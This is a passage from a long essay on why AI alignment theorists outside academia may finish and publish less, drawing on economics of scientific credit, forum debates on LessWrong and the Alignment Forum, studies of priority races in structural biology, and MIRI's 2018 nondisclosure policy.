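The same is true inside academia, where reviewers are mostly unpaid. Transformer describes reviewing in computer science as hard, obligatory and unpaid, and says that more and more overworked academics leave it to ChatGPT. But the obligation makes a difference. An editor asks a specific person to review a paper by a certain date, and someone who always refuses may lose the editor's goodwill, whereas nobody has to read a forum post. One commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post expected careful feedback to be scarce because it takes effort to give, and thought authors would ask for too little of it because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive.

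### Whether authors who post for free need a reward

Dasgupta and David explained why researchers disclose findings they could have kept secret. Forum authors already disclose theirs without being paid, often within days of having the idea, so it seems odd to say that they lack an incentive to disclose.

The reply is that disclosing an idea takes much less work than finishing it, checking it and explaining it to strangers. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours, not counting background reading, writing a forum post about the case for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Rice then logged another 89 hours turning the post into a preprint, and the co-author, David Manheim, spent between 20 and 60. Some of that time went on margins and a more scholarly tone, which Manheim thought added nothing of substance, but much of it went on new text, figures and citations, which Manheim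 considered real improvements.

The incentive to finish a paper depends on the extra credit for finishing it. In an invented example, a forum author gets 50 units of credit for a rough post and only 10 more for a finished paper, while a university theorist gets 5 for a rough draft and 55 more for the paper. Both can earn 60 in total. If finishing takes 100 hours, and each hour would earn 0.3 units on other work, finishing means giving up 30 units. The university theorist therefore finishes the paper, and the forum author starts another post. So a forum can reward its authors generously and still give them too little reason to finish their papers.

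Krueger suggested, "cynically", that unfinished work also protects its author, because anyone who wants to pursue the idea has to talk to the author, and no better-qualified rival demolishes it or makes it obsolete. Commenters on Krueger's post found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. One of them thought it much more likely that researchers exaggerate how hard it is to write papers because they find it boring and frustrating. That explanation fits the argument about credit at least as well as Krueger's does, because people usually need some reward for doing boring work. Another commenter argued that most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so a researcher who considers only whether it is worth their own time will publish less than the field needs.

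The reply does change the theory. Dasgupta and David worried about secrecy, whereas Krueger's complaint is mostly about work that is public but unfinished. Some alignment theory was also secret. Shimi noted in 2021 that MIRI kept its research private by default. But Shimi also worried about publishing dangerous information, and an organisation with that worry may withhold its work however much credit it would get for publishing.

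### Three predictions

If the argument is right, alignment theorists outside academia should write up and disclose a smaller share of their results than comparable theorists in universities. The gap should be largest for finished papers and smallest for rough posts, which take little effort to write. A belief that time is short could also cause such a gap, and it might keep people from writing even if they were professors. Jacob Hilton, who was running ARC at the time, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel that they can't be "standing around writing".

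Errors should also go unnoticed longer, because it is nobody's job to look for them and finding one brings little credit. Popular posts get scrutiny anyway, so this should happen mainly in work that few people read. It will be hard to measure, since work with an undiscovered error looks the same as correct work.

Finally, a lack of academic credit should lead later work to build less on earlier work. Half-finished results are hard to use, unchecked ones are risky, and researchers can't build on posts they never see. We would also expect forum authors and academics to duplicate each other's results. Transformer found researchers in natural language processing complaining that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, repeat academic results, though that field is more experimental than theoretical. Small fields also produce less follow-up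 work than large ones, whatever their rewards, so alignment theory should be compared with academic specialties of about the same size.

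## The case that forums and nonprofits do as well, or better

People who defend how alignment theorists currently work make two separate claims. One is that readers' votes, reputation among colleagues and concern about AI already serve the purpose that academic credit serves in universities. The other is that academic credit would make the research worse. Someone could accept either claim without the other. A theorist might think that forums check proofs badly and still not want tenure committees involved in the field. Another might like the forums but see no harm in also submitting papers to a conference.

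### Why the Alignment Forum's founders chose a forum

In 2018 the Alignment Forum's founders wanted researchers from many organisations, with very different approaches, to talk to one another. OpenAI, DeepMind and some individual theorists had blogs, but the founders thought no existing site suited a discussion among the 50 to 100 people then in the field. They hoped the discussion would produce shared standards and methods. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* lists a forum's advantages over a journal: authors publish immediately, many readers rate each post, and anyone can pass on a link.

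The founders also wanted researchers to post the kind of remark they might make to a colleague at a workshop. Journals don't print such remarks, and Strevens doubted that credit for publications would get scientists to share anything so minor. On a forum, researchers can get a little credit even for a comment. In nearly three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is four or five comments per post, more than the number of responses most papers get from reviewers, though a comment may be only one line long.

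Before the launch, the founders asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, and clearer explanations or summaries of earlier work averaged 3.7. The gap fits the worry that forum authors have too little reason to finish their work. But a 3.7 still means users wanted such a post every few weeks, and academics prize novelty too.

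Speed is the forum's clearest advantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". The delay matters most for experiments on current models. It matters less for a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents, which won't go out of date in three months, although there may be less time left to use it.

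### Wei Dai's argument for online discussion

Wei Dai's *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017) explains in more detail how a forum might replace reviewers. Dai, who had earlier proposed a theory of rational choice called updateless decision theory, was responding to people who said that without peer review, researchers would be overwhelmed with work by cranks.

On LessWrong, Dai judged posts on familiar subjects directly, and used votes and other people's comments to decide which of the rest deserved attention. Every specialist can see all the new work in their field, so only one needs to notice a promising post and alert the others. Comments are public, so a careless one does some harm to its writer's reputation, whereas a journal's reviewers are usually anonymous.

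The advantage could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 50 specialists, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of recognising that an unusual idea is good. If all 50 read a post about it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If an editor sends it to two of them, the chance is about 10 per cent. If only five read the post, the chance is 23 per cent, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how many specialists read it. Fifty readers are also more likely than two to include someone who mistakenly likes a bad idea.

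Dai was describing a way to filter out bad work and draw attention to good work, which is easier than checking a long proof. Even so, one academic replied that academics had given up on spotting cranks because it took so much effort, and reported giving up on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics could look only at posts that already had many votes or praise from people they trusted. That would save them time, but somebody would still have to read each post first.

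Another commenter had published a paper in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The commenter thought those two people might have ignored the paper if it had only been posted online. The journal made them look for mistakes and write a couple of pages each. This is probably the best reply to Dai, because a forum leaves it to chance whether anyone checks a paper that carefully.

A third commenter, who was near the top of LessWrong's karma rankings, thought that people solve problems together partly for status, and found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. The commenter assumed that Dai was an exception. Dai disagreed, saying that status was a significant motive and that updateless decision theory would probably not have existed without LessWrong and two older mailing lists, which supplied both motivation and feedback. This is one person's recollection,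 but it suggests that a forum can reward theorists enough for them to produce new theory.

How long the reward lasts depends on who is reading. The same commenter complained that LessWrong had lost the prominent members whose attention had made posting there worthwhile. The site's relaunch later that year was partly an attempt to bring them back. The commenter added that Yudkowsky's very popular Harry Potter fan fiction had led people to write more fan fiction but had brought few of them into research.

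### Reputation among open-source programmers

Economists had already studied a similar puzzle in open-source software, where thousands of skilled programmers were writing programs that anyone can use and modify, many of them without pay. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued that "career concerns" explain much of this, because programmers do the work partly to show future employers how good they are. The work may bring them job offers, shares in a company, access to investors and the admiration of their peers. They may also enjoy it, or get better at their paid jobs.

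Hann and colleagues tested part of this idea on three projects of the Apache Software Foundation between 1998 and 2002. Contributing more did not raise a programmer's wages, but programmers with a higher rank in the foundation, which awarded ranks on merit, earned 13 to 27 per cent more, depending on the rank. The researchers allowed for experience, but talent might still explain some of the gap, since gifted programmers would tend to earn both promotions and high wages. If forums work in the same way, a long list of posts will help a theorist's career less than recognition from other theorists, such as membership of the Alignment Forum.

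*Open-source software arouses researchers' curiosity*, a column about Lerner and Tirole's work, likened open-source development to scientific peer review because many people contribute gradual improvements to both. The comparison fails for theory because theory cannot be tested in the same way. A user who cannot read a program's code can still run it and report a crash, but someone has to read a proof about idealised agents to find a false lemma. A computer can check a fully formal proof, but not whether its definitions capture what people mean by a safe AI system. A theorist's reputation therefore depends almost entirely on what other theorists think, while a programmer's depends partly on whether the software works.

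### Wanting the problem solved by anyone

Many alignment theorists chose the subject because they think that advanced AI could be catastrophic. People who believe this have a reason to want the problem solved no matter who solves it. In the earlier model of when to publish, such a researcher puts no value on credit, but secrecy is now worse than useless, because keeping a helpful result from other people delays the solution. The value of a month of secrecy, *g*, is negative, so the researcher publishes at once, even without a rival. (If the result looks dangerous, the same motive is a reason to hide it.)

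Altruism explains why researchers share their work better than it explains why they check other people's. Altruists should count other people's time as well as their own, so they should be willing to write the ten-hour review in the earlier example, which saved readers thirty hours. But suppose a reviewer believes that an hour of their own research does four times as much good as an hour of a typical reader's time. Spending the ten hours on research would then do as much good as saving readers forty hours, so the review would not be worth writing. People who have staked their careers on one approach to an urgent problem may well believe something like that.

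Members of the field seem to want more checking than they supply. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal for reviewers from early 2023, reports that many people wished the field had more of a review process, among them some researchers and some staff of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The appeal's writer agreed but had not set up anything official, for lack of time and because the field had few shared standards to review against. Public goods are usually undersupplied in this way, and concern about AI did not prevent it. The appeal is weak evidence about how forums compare with universities, though, since plenty of academics also wish for better reviewing.

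People who care about the outcome do not always work on the most important problems either. *Interesting vs. Important Work*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, criticizes them for drifting towards work that interests them. It notes that writing a paper or a post is easier and more enjoyable than solving a problem.

### What the membership dispute shows about reputation

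If theorists' standing depends on one another's opinions, it matters whether those opinions reward being right or merely fitting in. A 2021 quarrel over joining the Alignment Forum gives some idea. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a doctoral student who worked on interpreting machine-learning models described applying three times and getting no answer. The student's co-author, Owen Shen, who was already a member, asked a moderator, who explained that the main way in was to post on LessWrong and hope for a promotion.

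The two of them then used Shen's account to publish a review of the field, with summaries of 70 papers. The student could not reply to comments on it. A moderator still declined to admit the student, and it turned out that nobody was in charge of admissions. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it with other researchers, than to get this post onto the forum.

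A moderator apologised and blamed a bug for the trouble with replies, but defended the policy. When the founders were planning the site, almost every researcher they consulted had said they would not take part in an open forum, because the quality is so low. Members can also promote other people's posts, so the moderator compared joining to becoming a journal's editor rather than one of its authors. Anyone could still post on LessWrong. Explaining every promotion decision would take two or three people working full time.

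These points are reasonable, and academics don't choose journal editors very openly either. But the moderator also said that the team "basically never" invited people unless it trusted them a lot and they had a long record of alignment work that it thought was good. The team had considered inviting the student and decided against it. Yet the moderator called the joint post "great", admitted knowing little of the literature on the student's subject, and thought the decision might look silly in hindsight. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, an administrator said people usually got in by writing LessWrong comments that members promote, attending certain events, or being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work.

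Nobody in the dispute said that the student had made a mistake or had the wrong opinions about AI. The obstacle was that the people deciding did not know the student's field well and did not yet value it. That is different from rewarding agreement, but it could do similar harm, because a researcher with a correct result in an unfamiliar field would be slow to gain any standing from it.

One of the forum's designers accepted that the system was not working. The plan had been to set a very high standard for membership, which made the standard hard to spell out, and to make membership matter as little as possible. A moderator proposed a review queue during the discussion, and by August 2021 non-members could submit posts directly, under the rules described earlier. Membership still depended on existing members' excitement, which reflects how interesting a person's work seems, and members can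 be excited by a paper without having read its proofs.

Universities have the same weakness, since tenure letters also report what colleagues think, but the letter writers usually come from more institutions. In AI safety, Transformer found that funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, and warned that they might mistake groupthink for truth. This complicates Dai's point about public comments. Commenters will take more care when a careless criticism might embarrass them, but they may not criticise at all if they may need a job or a grant from the author's friends.

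Transformer cited the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability as an example of groupthink. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers associated with them. Hendrycks has research priorities of his own, but others' complaints have also changed. In 2021 a moderator worried that the forum was overlooking work on interpreting models, and by late 2025 critics complained that too many people were doing it. Both complaints are about which subjects insiders favour, so they are little evidence of whether insiders notice errors in the work they like.

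### Whether academic credit would steer theorists to the wrong problems

The main argument that academic credit does harm is about how researchers choose problems. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for moving more of the field into universities, because having to publish forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One commenter objected that the need to publish leads academics to study current machine-learning systems and avoid uncertain, longer-term questions. The commenter added that academics pick subproblems they can solve quickly, without working out what makes alignment hard.

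Suppose a theorist can spend three years on a deep problem, with a 10 per cent chance of solving it, or on a subproblem, with a 90 per cent chance. Solving the deep problem would bring the world 1,000 units of benefit and solving the subproblem 10, so the expected benefits are 100 and 9. But if peers would give 50 units of credit for solving the deep problem and 8 for the subproblem, the expected credit is 5 and 7.2, and a theorist who wants the most credit picks the subproblem.

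The distortion arises because credit rises less steeply than the value of the result. A nonprofit theorist whose grant runs out in two years has much the same reason to choose the subproblem, and a tenured professor can take the risk more easily. The example therefore counts against any reward that depends on quick results, including some that nonprofits use now. It favours forums only if their readers and funders give more credit for ambitious attempts that fail.

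Some evidence suggests that academic venues favor certain topics. The moderator in the membership dispute said that work on interpreting models was much easier to publish in computer-science journals than work on agent foundations. But the Conference on Learning Theory accepted Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning, which has little to do with today's chatbots. No one in these debates compared the problems that similar theorists chose inside and outside universities.

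The post's author replied that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, and that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had worked in an academic way. The author also argued that a little distortion would be better than the field's current inability to measure much progress. Another commenter answered that everyone would like well-defined problems, but alignment researchers had not yet agreed on the right questions. A third feared that if theorists simplified the problems too much, academics would solve the easy versions and conclude that alignment was easy.

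They also disagreed about who had made more progress. The commenter who thought the field still had no agreed questions said that researchers outside academia, including Kosoy, had made more progress on the concrete theoretical problems than anyone inside it. The post's author pointed out that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. On a similar post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a commenter argued that alignment needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. That is an objection to counting nearby academic research as alignment work, and it would not apply to a professor who worked on alignment full time.

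Dai worried more about institutions than about individual choices. The people who built academia's reward system did not intend its bad incentives, and many academics and funders would like to remove them, yet the incentives persist. Ideally a community would reward a publication only when it led to something useful, but counting papers is much easier. Dai compared academia to a "basin of attraction", a region that pulls in whatever comes near it. Funders who could not judge progress directly would start to look at publications, nonprofits would adopt academic habits to compete for funding, and the forums would follow.

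Dai thought forums would have some bad incentives too, but wanted institutions with different faults, so that each would find results the others missed. This resembles the economists' case for keeping both Science and Technology. When a commenter suggested awarding grants based on a mailing list's discussions, Dai objected that online discussion probably works well partly because "there's no money riding on them". That condition seems doubtful in 2026, because theorists' salaries come from a few funders, some of whose staff follow the forums, so a reputation made there can be worth a good deal of money.

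### Keeping credit but dropping review before publication

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, separate competition for credit from peer review before publication, which tend to be combined in the argument about academia. They want scientists to keep competing for credit but publish without waiting for reviewers' permission. Authors would post a paper in an online archive when they thought it was ready, and revise it as comments came in. Journals would select papers from the archive and send those for review. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this, with journal acceptance serving as a kind of prize.

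The priority rule would still apply, with the date of posting deciding who was first. Heesen and Bright distinguish short-run credit, which comes from getting into a good journal, from long-run credit, which comes from citations, awards and a place in textbooks. When an editor and a few reviewers accept a paper, they predict that other scientists will use it, and citations later show whether those scientists did. Dasgupta and David's argument depends on scientists expecting recognition for real achievements, and Heesen and Bright think long-run credit gives them that expectation.

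Heesen and Bright expect that results would come out sooner, libraries would save money, editors would have less power, and scientists could decide for themselves how much time to spend reviewing. They expect little change in how well science detects fraud or sorts good papers from bad, because they find little evidence that reviewers do either reliably. They don't promise bolder research either. Anyone who wants citations has to work on what other scientists care about, so fashions would continue. On this account, the pressure comes from credit itself, which counts against blaming peer review for academics' choice of problems.

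Heesen and Bright worry more about two other possible effects of dropping peer review. Journalists and policymakers use review as a guarantee, and it is unclear what they would use instead. Famous authors might also get an even larger share of the attention, a tendency that Merton called the Matthew effect. Heesen and Bright say the evidence on both is too thin to decide. They then compare the two systems issue by issue, counting only the issues where the evidence clearly favours one side, and all of those favour dropping review. This method treats an unknown effect as no effect, so it would miss a serious but unmeasured harm. They concede that this makes their conclusion uncertain.

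A published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), objects that critics of review before publication ignore the burden of changing over, some ways in which such review avoids bias, and the drawbacks of having many more papers. The first objection wouldn't apply to alignment theorists on forums, because they never had to get past reviewers there. The other two apply quite well, because forum readers normally see an author's username before they vote, and anyone looking for a good proof has to find it among everything else people post.

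In a shorter version for general readers, Bright and Heesen compare their system to Reddit and Rotten Tomatoes. Scientists would comment and vote, and readers could sort papers either by everyone's votes or by those of certified experts, such as people with a relevant doctorate. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, with their separate karma scores, already come close to this. But they lack a journal that goes back over the posts and picks out the best, and an easy way to make sure that somebody reads the obscure ones. Heesen and Bright suggest that people acting somewhat like editors could ask for reviews of newly published papers, which would guarantee each one a few readers.

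So their argument supports the way forums publish, but not the idea that theorists can do without academic credit. Its premise is that scientists' careers depend on credit, which makes them share results and respond to one another. A forum post that only other forum authors cite earns its author much less of that credit.

In *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), on the blog The Sooty Empiric, Bright still calls review before publication "a very bad system for picking out high quality work". But Bright also warns junior scholars that, as things stand, not even trying to get a paper through peer review can count against them. A young theorist who publishes only on forums runs that risk if they later apply for a university job.

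## Do researchers publish less when credit is weak?

If Dasgupta and David are right, researchers who get little credit for publishing should disclose less. The best measurements come from biology, where economists have estimated how much a scientist gains by being first and how willing scientists are to give up pay to publish. The evidence about alignment theorists is mostly what a few of them have said about their own unpublished work.

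### How much being first is worth

Races for priority are hard to study because losers often drop their projects without publishing, and because in most fields it is hard to tell whether two papers contain the same result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 molecular structures, nearly all of them proteins. A team may take months or years to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, but there is essentially one right answer. Most journals require the team to deposit the structure in the archive before the paper appears, so the archive also holds finished projects that were never published. It keeps each deposit confidential until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does.

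Hill and Stein studied races in which two teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, so neither team could have copied the other. They counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner and the other as scooped. They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex a week before a team at Leiden did, and Irvine's structure became public two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and had 52 citations after five years. The Leiden paper, which was still under review when the Irvine paper came out, appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and had 39.

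Across all the races, scooped projects received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners over five years. The losers therefore got about 44 per cent of the combined citations, whereas economists' models of such races usually assume that the loser gets nothing. Scooped projects were also a fifth less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and where the papers were published explains most of the lost citations. Editors at top journals seem reluctant to take a scooped paper unless it is already well into review. Readers seem to mind less, since they cite a scooped paper only about 4 per cent less than a winning paper in the same journal.

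The penalty also depends on how late the loser is. Papers that came out within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those that came out eight months later lost about half. (Some of the late teams may have chosen to take longer, so the delay itself may not account for all of that loss.)

Scientists who lost a race also received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other papers over the next five years. The drop was 34 per cent for novices, who had first published no more than seven years earlier, and 16 per cent for veterans. Novices were also 12 per cent less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during those years. Those who kept publishing produced about as many papers as before. After ten years, the effects were smaller and less certain.

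About 28 per cent of winning teams came from the top 50 universities, compared with 22 per cent of losing teams, so luck did not decide every race. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' experience, location and university, their estimates hardly changed. In races between labs of similar standing, the winner still got about 55 per cent of the citations.

Between labs of different standing, reputation mattered more than being first. A prominent lab that beat a little-known one got 65 per cent of the citations, but a little-known lab that beat a prominent one got only 46 per cent. An alignment theorist who posts a result under a pseudonym before a famous professor publishes the same thing might well get an even smaller share.

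Scientists greatly overestimate both the chance of being scooped and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a promising project. On average, the biologists put their chance of being scooped before publication at 27 per cent, but the actual figure in the archive is 3 per cent. If scooped, they expected to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the actual loss is 21 per cent. The question described a high-profile race, but even in the most similar real races the chance was only 8 per cent and the loss about 14 per cent.

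People respond to the reward they expect, so this pessimism may cause some of the effects that economists attribute to the priority rule. In the earlier model of when to publish, a researcher who expected to lose 59 per cent of the credit would publish at once, even in the two cases where it was better to wait.

### Whether scientists abandon results that have lost some of their credit

Hill and Stein measured the reward for priority, not how far disclosure depends on it. But their data provide a rough test of that too, because being scooped lowers the credit for a result after the scientists have done the work. Winners published 88 per cent of their projects and scooped teams about 85 per cent, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Most scooped biologists evidently still thought the paper worth publishing, although they probably expected to lose far more credit than they did. In the survey, only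 6 per cent said they would abandon the manuscript.

This is some evidence against the view that disclosure is very sensitive to credit. However, biologists usually deposit a structure at about the time they submit the paper, so most of these teams had little left to write. A theorist with a proof in a notebook has to decide whether to publish before doing the writing, which can take a lot of work. Issa Rice, for example, spent 89 hours turning a forum post into a preprint.

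Teams that learned of a rival's success after collecting their data but before depositing a structure spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams scooped later. They added more proteins and wrote more about what the protein does, which probably made the finished paper more useful. The archive cannot show how many other teams gave up at that stage, because they would never have deposited anything.

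Structural biology also shows that strong credit doesn't make scientists open about everything. Four in five surveyed biologists said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them. For decades, many crystallographers, who work out these structures from X-ray data, were also unwilling to deposit them in the archive because each one was expensive to produce and easy for a competitor to use. The archive's staff tried direct appeals, public pressure and prize draws. Then, from the early 1990s, most journals made a deposit a condition of publication, and Hill and Stein now consider the archive a nearly complete record of the field's discoveries.

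These scientists already got credit for their papers, but after the change they had to disclose the structure to get it. A forum has no such requirement. An author can announce a theorem with a sketch of the proof, get most of the karma and never post the rest.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Another way to tell how much scientists value publishing is to see whether they accept lower pay for it. Simply comparing salaries is misleading, because more able scientists tend both to earn more and to end up in jobs where they can publish. Suppose an able scientist could earn 100 at a secretive firm but takes 90 at an open one, while a less able scientist earns 70 at a secretive firm. The first scientist earns 20 more than the second, despite giving up 10 to be able to publish.

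Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, explains how the economist Scott Stern dealt with this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and compared the job offers each had received. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people. Stern rated each employer by whether it allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their own research. The more scientific employers seemed to pay more when Stern compared offers to different people, but they paid less when Stern compared offers to the same person, even after leaving out academic jobs.

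Williams also sets out the model behind the comparison. Let γ be the scientist's ability, and let β be the extra profit that a scientific approach brings the firm per unit of ability. The scientist receives a share φ of that profit, and values working in a scientific way at α per unit of ability. A scientific firm's offer then differs from another firm's by

γ(φβ − α).

If scientific firms pay less, the value scientists place on the arrangement (α) must be larger than their share of the extra profit (φβ). The pay cut understates that value because the profit share offsets part of it.

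Stern's sample was small and came from one profession. The method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious, and that the scientific jobs were not better or worse in some way Stern could not observe. It is also unclear whether the biologists accepted lower pay in order to publish. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein later built a model on Stern's finding in which scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own projects. Many alignment theorists already have that freedom, at nonprofits or on personal grants. Scientists may also take a pay cut now because publications will help them get a better job later, which would fit the argument about credit.

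Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists the lowest salary they would accept from firms that allowed publishing and from firms that restricted it. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up, so a firm that restricts publishing may be able to save on wages only if it hires weaker researchers.

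*The Price of Silence* also found that scientists who saw publications mainly as a help in the job market wanted less compensation for giving up the right to publish than those who saw them as a way to advance knowledge. Money presumably makes up for a lost career advantage more easily than for a lost contribution to science. Many alignment theorists resemble the second group, since they joined the field because they were worried about AI. This favours the view that they would disclose their results without academic credit. But the scientists were asked whether an employer would let them publish, and someone who would hate to be silenced may still put off writing a paper.

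### How employers and researchers bargain over disclosure

A researcher's employer may have its own view about what to publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models the decision as a bargain between a scientist and a firm. The two can agree to keep a result secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. The scientist cares about wages and recognition, while the firm cares about profit and fears that publication will help its competitors.

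In an invented example with no patent, a firm would make 100 from a secret result but only 80 from a published one, and publication would bring the scientist recognition worth 30. Gans and colleagues assume that the two have equal bargaining power, so under secrecy each gets 50. If they publish, the scientist accepts a wage of 25, which with the recognition comes to 55, and the firm also keeps 55. Both therefore prefer to publish. If the recognition were worth only 10, publishing would leave each with 45, and they would agree on secrecy.

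Part of the recognition in the model comes later, as citations, and only if the next generation of researchers publishes too. Suppose citations account for 20 of the 30 units. A scientist who expects later researchers to keep their work to themselves can count on only 10, so secrecy becomes the better choice. A habit of not publishing could sustain itself this way. The same might happen in a field where people continue to post but rarely write papers that cite one another.

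Patents can make firms more open, because a firm with a patent may have less to fear from publishing the science behind it. Gans and colleagues point out that publishing is most common in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. If firms allowed publishing only to save on wages, one might expect more publishing where patents are weak.

Alignment theorists at AI companies may face this kind of bargain, but a nonprofit usually has no profits to lose. In the example, if publishing cost the employer nothing, even recognition worth 1 would be enough for the two sides to agree to publish. Weak credit alone therefore doesn't explain well why a nonprofit would deliberately keep results secret. It more likely believes that releasing them would do harm, or that preparing them for release would take too much time.

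### Who could scoop an alignment theorist

Even in structural biology, only about one in twenty of the more than 67,000 projects in Hill and Stein's data was in a late race. Alignment theorists have far fewer possible rivals. CORAL had two researchers when it appealed for donations, and the 50 to 100 people in the whole field in 2018 were taking very different approaches.

The field has grown since then, and Resolution plans to hire dozens of people, but many of the new theorists will be colleagues, who have less reason to race one another than competing labs do. With or without academic credit, a theorist working on infra-Bayesianism could probably wait a year to publish a theorem without being scooped. The risk is presumably higher for questions about trained neural networks, which many academics and companies also study.

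When theorists do race for a result, the loser may do worse than in biology. Hill and Stein suggest that a scooped experiment still has some value as a replication, whereas a second paper with the same result in pure mathematics may attract less attention. That would give theorists who have rivals a stronger reason to hurry, but would make little difference to the rest.

Most alignment theorists rarely need to settle who was first, and the date on a forum post is enough when they do. Academic credit would therefore do more to get them to finish and explain their results than to get them to announce the results sooner. A theorist can earn credit for a clear, complete paper whether or not anyone else was working on the problem.

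### Results that theorists did not write up

The clearest direct evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is roughly how an AI system that acts only on what it can prove could justify building a successor at least as capable as itself. Soares said that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he wasn't spending much time writing papers.

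MIRI considered this result important. In its fundraising appeal that year, it called several recent pieces of public work "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers, one of which was Soares's. Donors therefore heard about some of MIRI's best work before they could read it.

Soares also explained why academic publishing had little appeal. Much of MIRI's work aimed at what it called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Soares knew of no AI venue for a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused. Such an insight usually sounds obvious once stated. Soares apologised that the papers written for academic venues had therefore explained the original confusion poorly.

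So Soares wanted to write one kind of paper but could get credit for another. If the same venues had given more credit, they would have rewarded more papers that left out what Soares considered the point. A venue that valued the kind of work Soares wanted to do might have led to better explanations. Meanwhile, MIRI was encouraging its researchers to treat exposition as a secondary priority even in their public work. A university department would find that hard to do with staff who needed tenure.

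A smaller sign of the same attitude appears in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which carried a "belated" announcement of Andrew Critch's 2019 paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. An organisation that relied on publications for its income would probably have told its supporters sooner.

But MIRI's researchers did publish. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists a good deal of public work from that year, including infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames (a new framework for thinking about agents), and a paper by Kosoy and Appel in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. MIRI cautions in the same update that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. These accounts show that some alignment theorists left important results unwritten, or were slow to write them up, for lack of time or interest, but not how often this happened. Many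 professors also leave papers unfinished.

### Why MIRI kept most of its research private

Soares left the paper unwritten partly because he had other priorities, but MIRI was also deliberately withholding work. It announced in the same 2018 update that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

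MIRI held back research partly because it feared helping people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which helps avoid errors but does not make computers faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own insights would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing them.

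Some researchers said this worry also made them avoid thinking about ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. Researchers said they thought more freely and discussed a wider range of ideas at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

MIRI had other reasons too. It was in a hurry, and thought it would make faster progress if its staff did not have to explain and defend half-formed ideas. It also doubted that outsiders would get much from those ideas. Soares compared the work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced these to a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations instead of reading the notebooks.

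Academic credit would have done little to overcome the fear of helping AI developers, but it could have changed a decision based on the time needed to explain the work, because it would have rewarded researchers for that time. MIRI's policy therefore combined deliberate secrecy with the kind of neglect that the argument about credit predicts, and it is hard to say how much work MIRI withheld for each reason.

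MIRI said it had not kept most of its research private years earlier because it expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback from outsiders, help other researchers less, and give donors less to judge it by. By 2018 it cared less about outreach and money was less of a constraint, so it said the policy "now seems workable". This fits Dasgupta and David's theory well, since MIRI disclosed less once it depended less on outsiders' approval and so had less reason to disclose. But MIRI's worries about AI were growing during the same years, and it is only one organisation.

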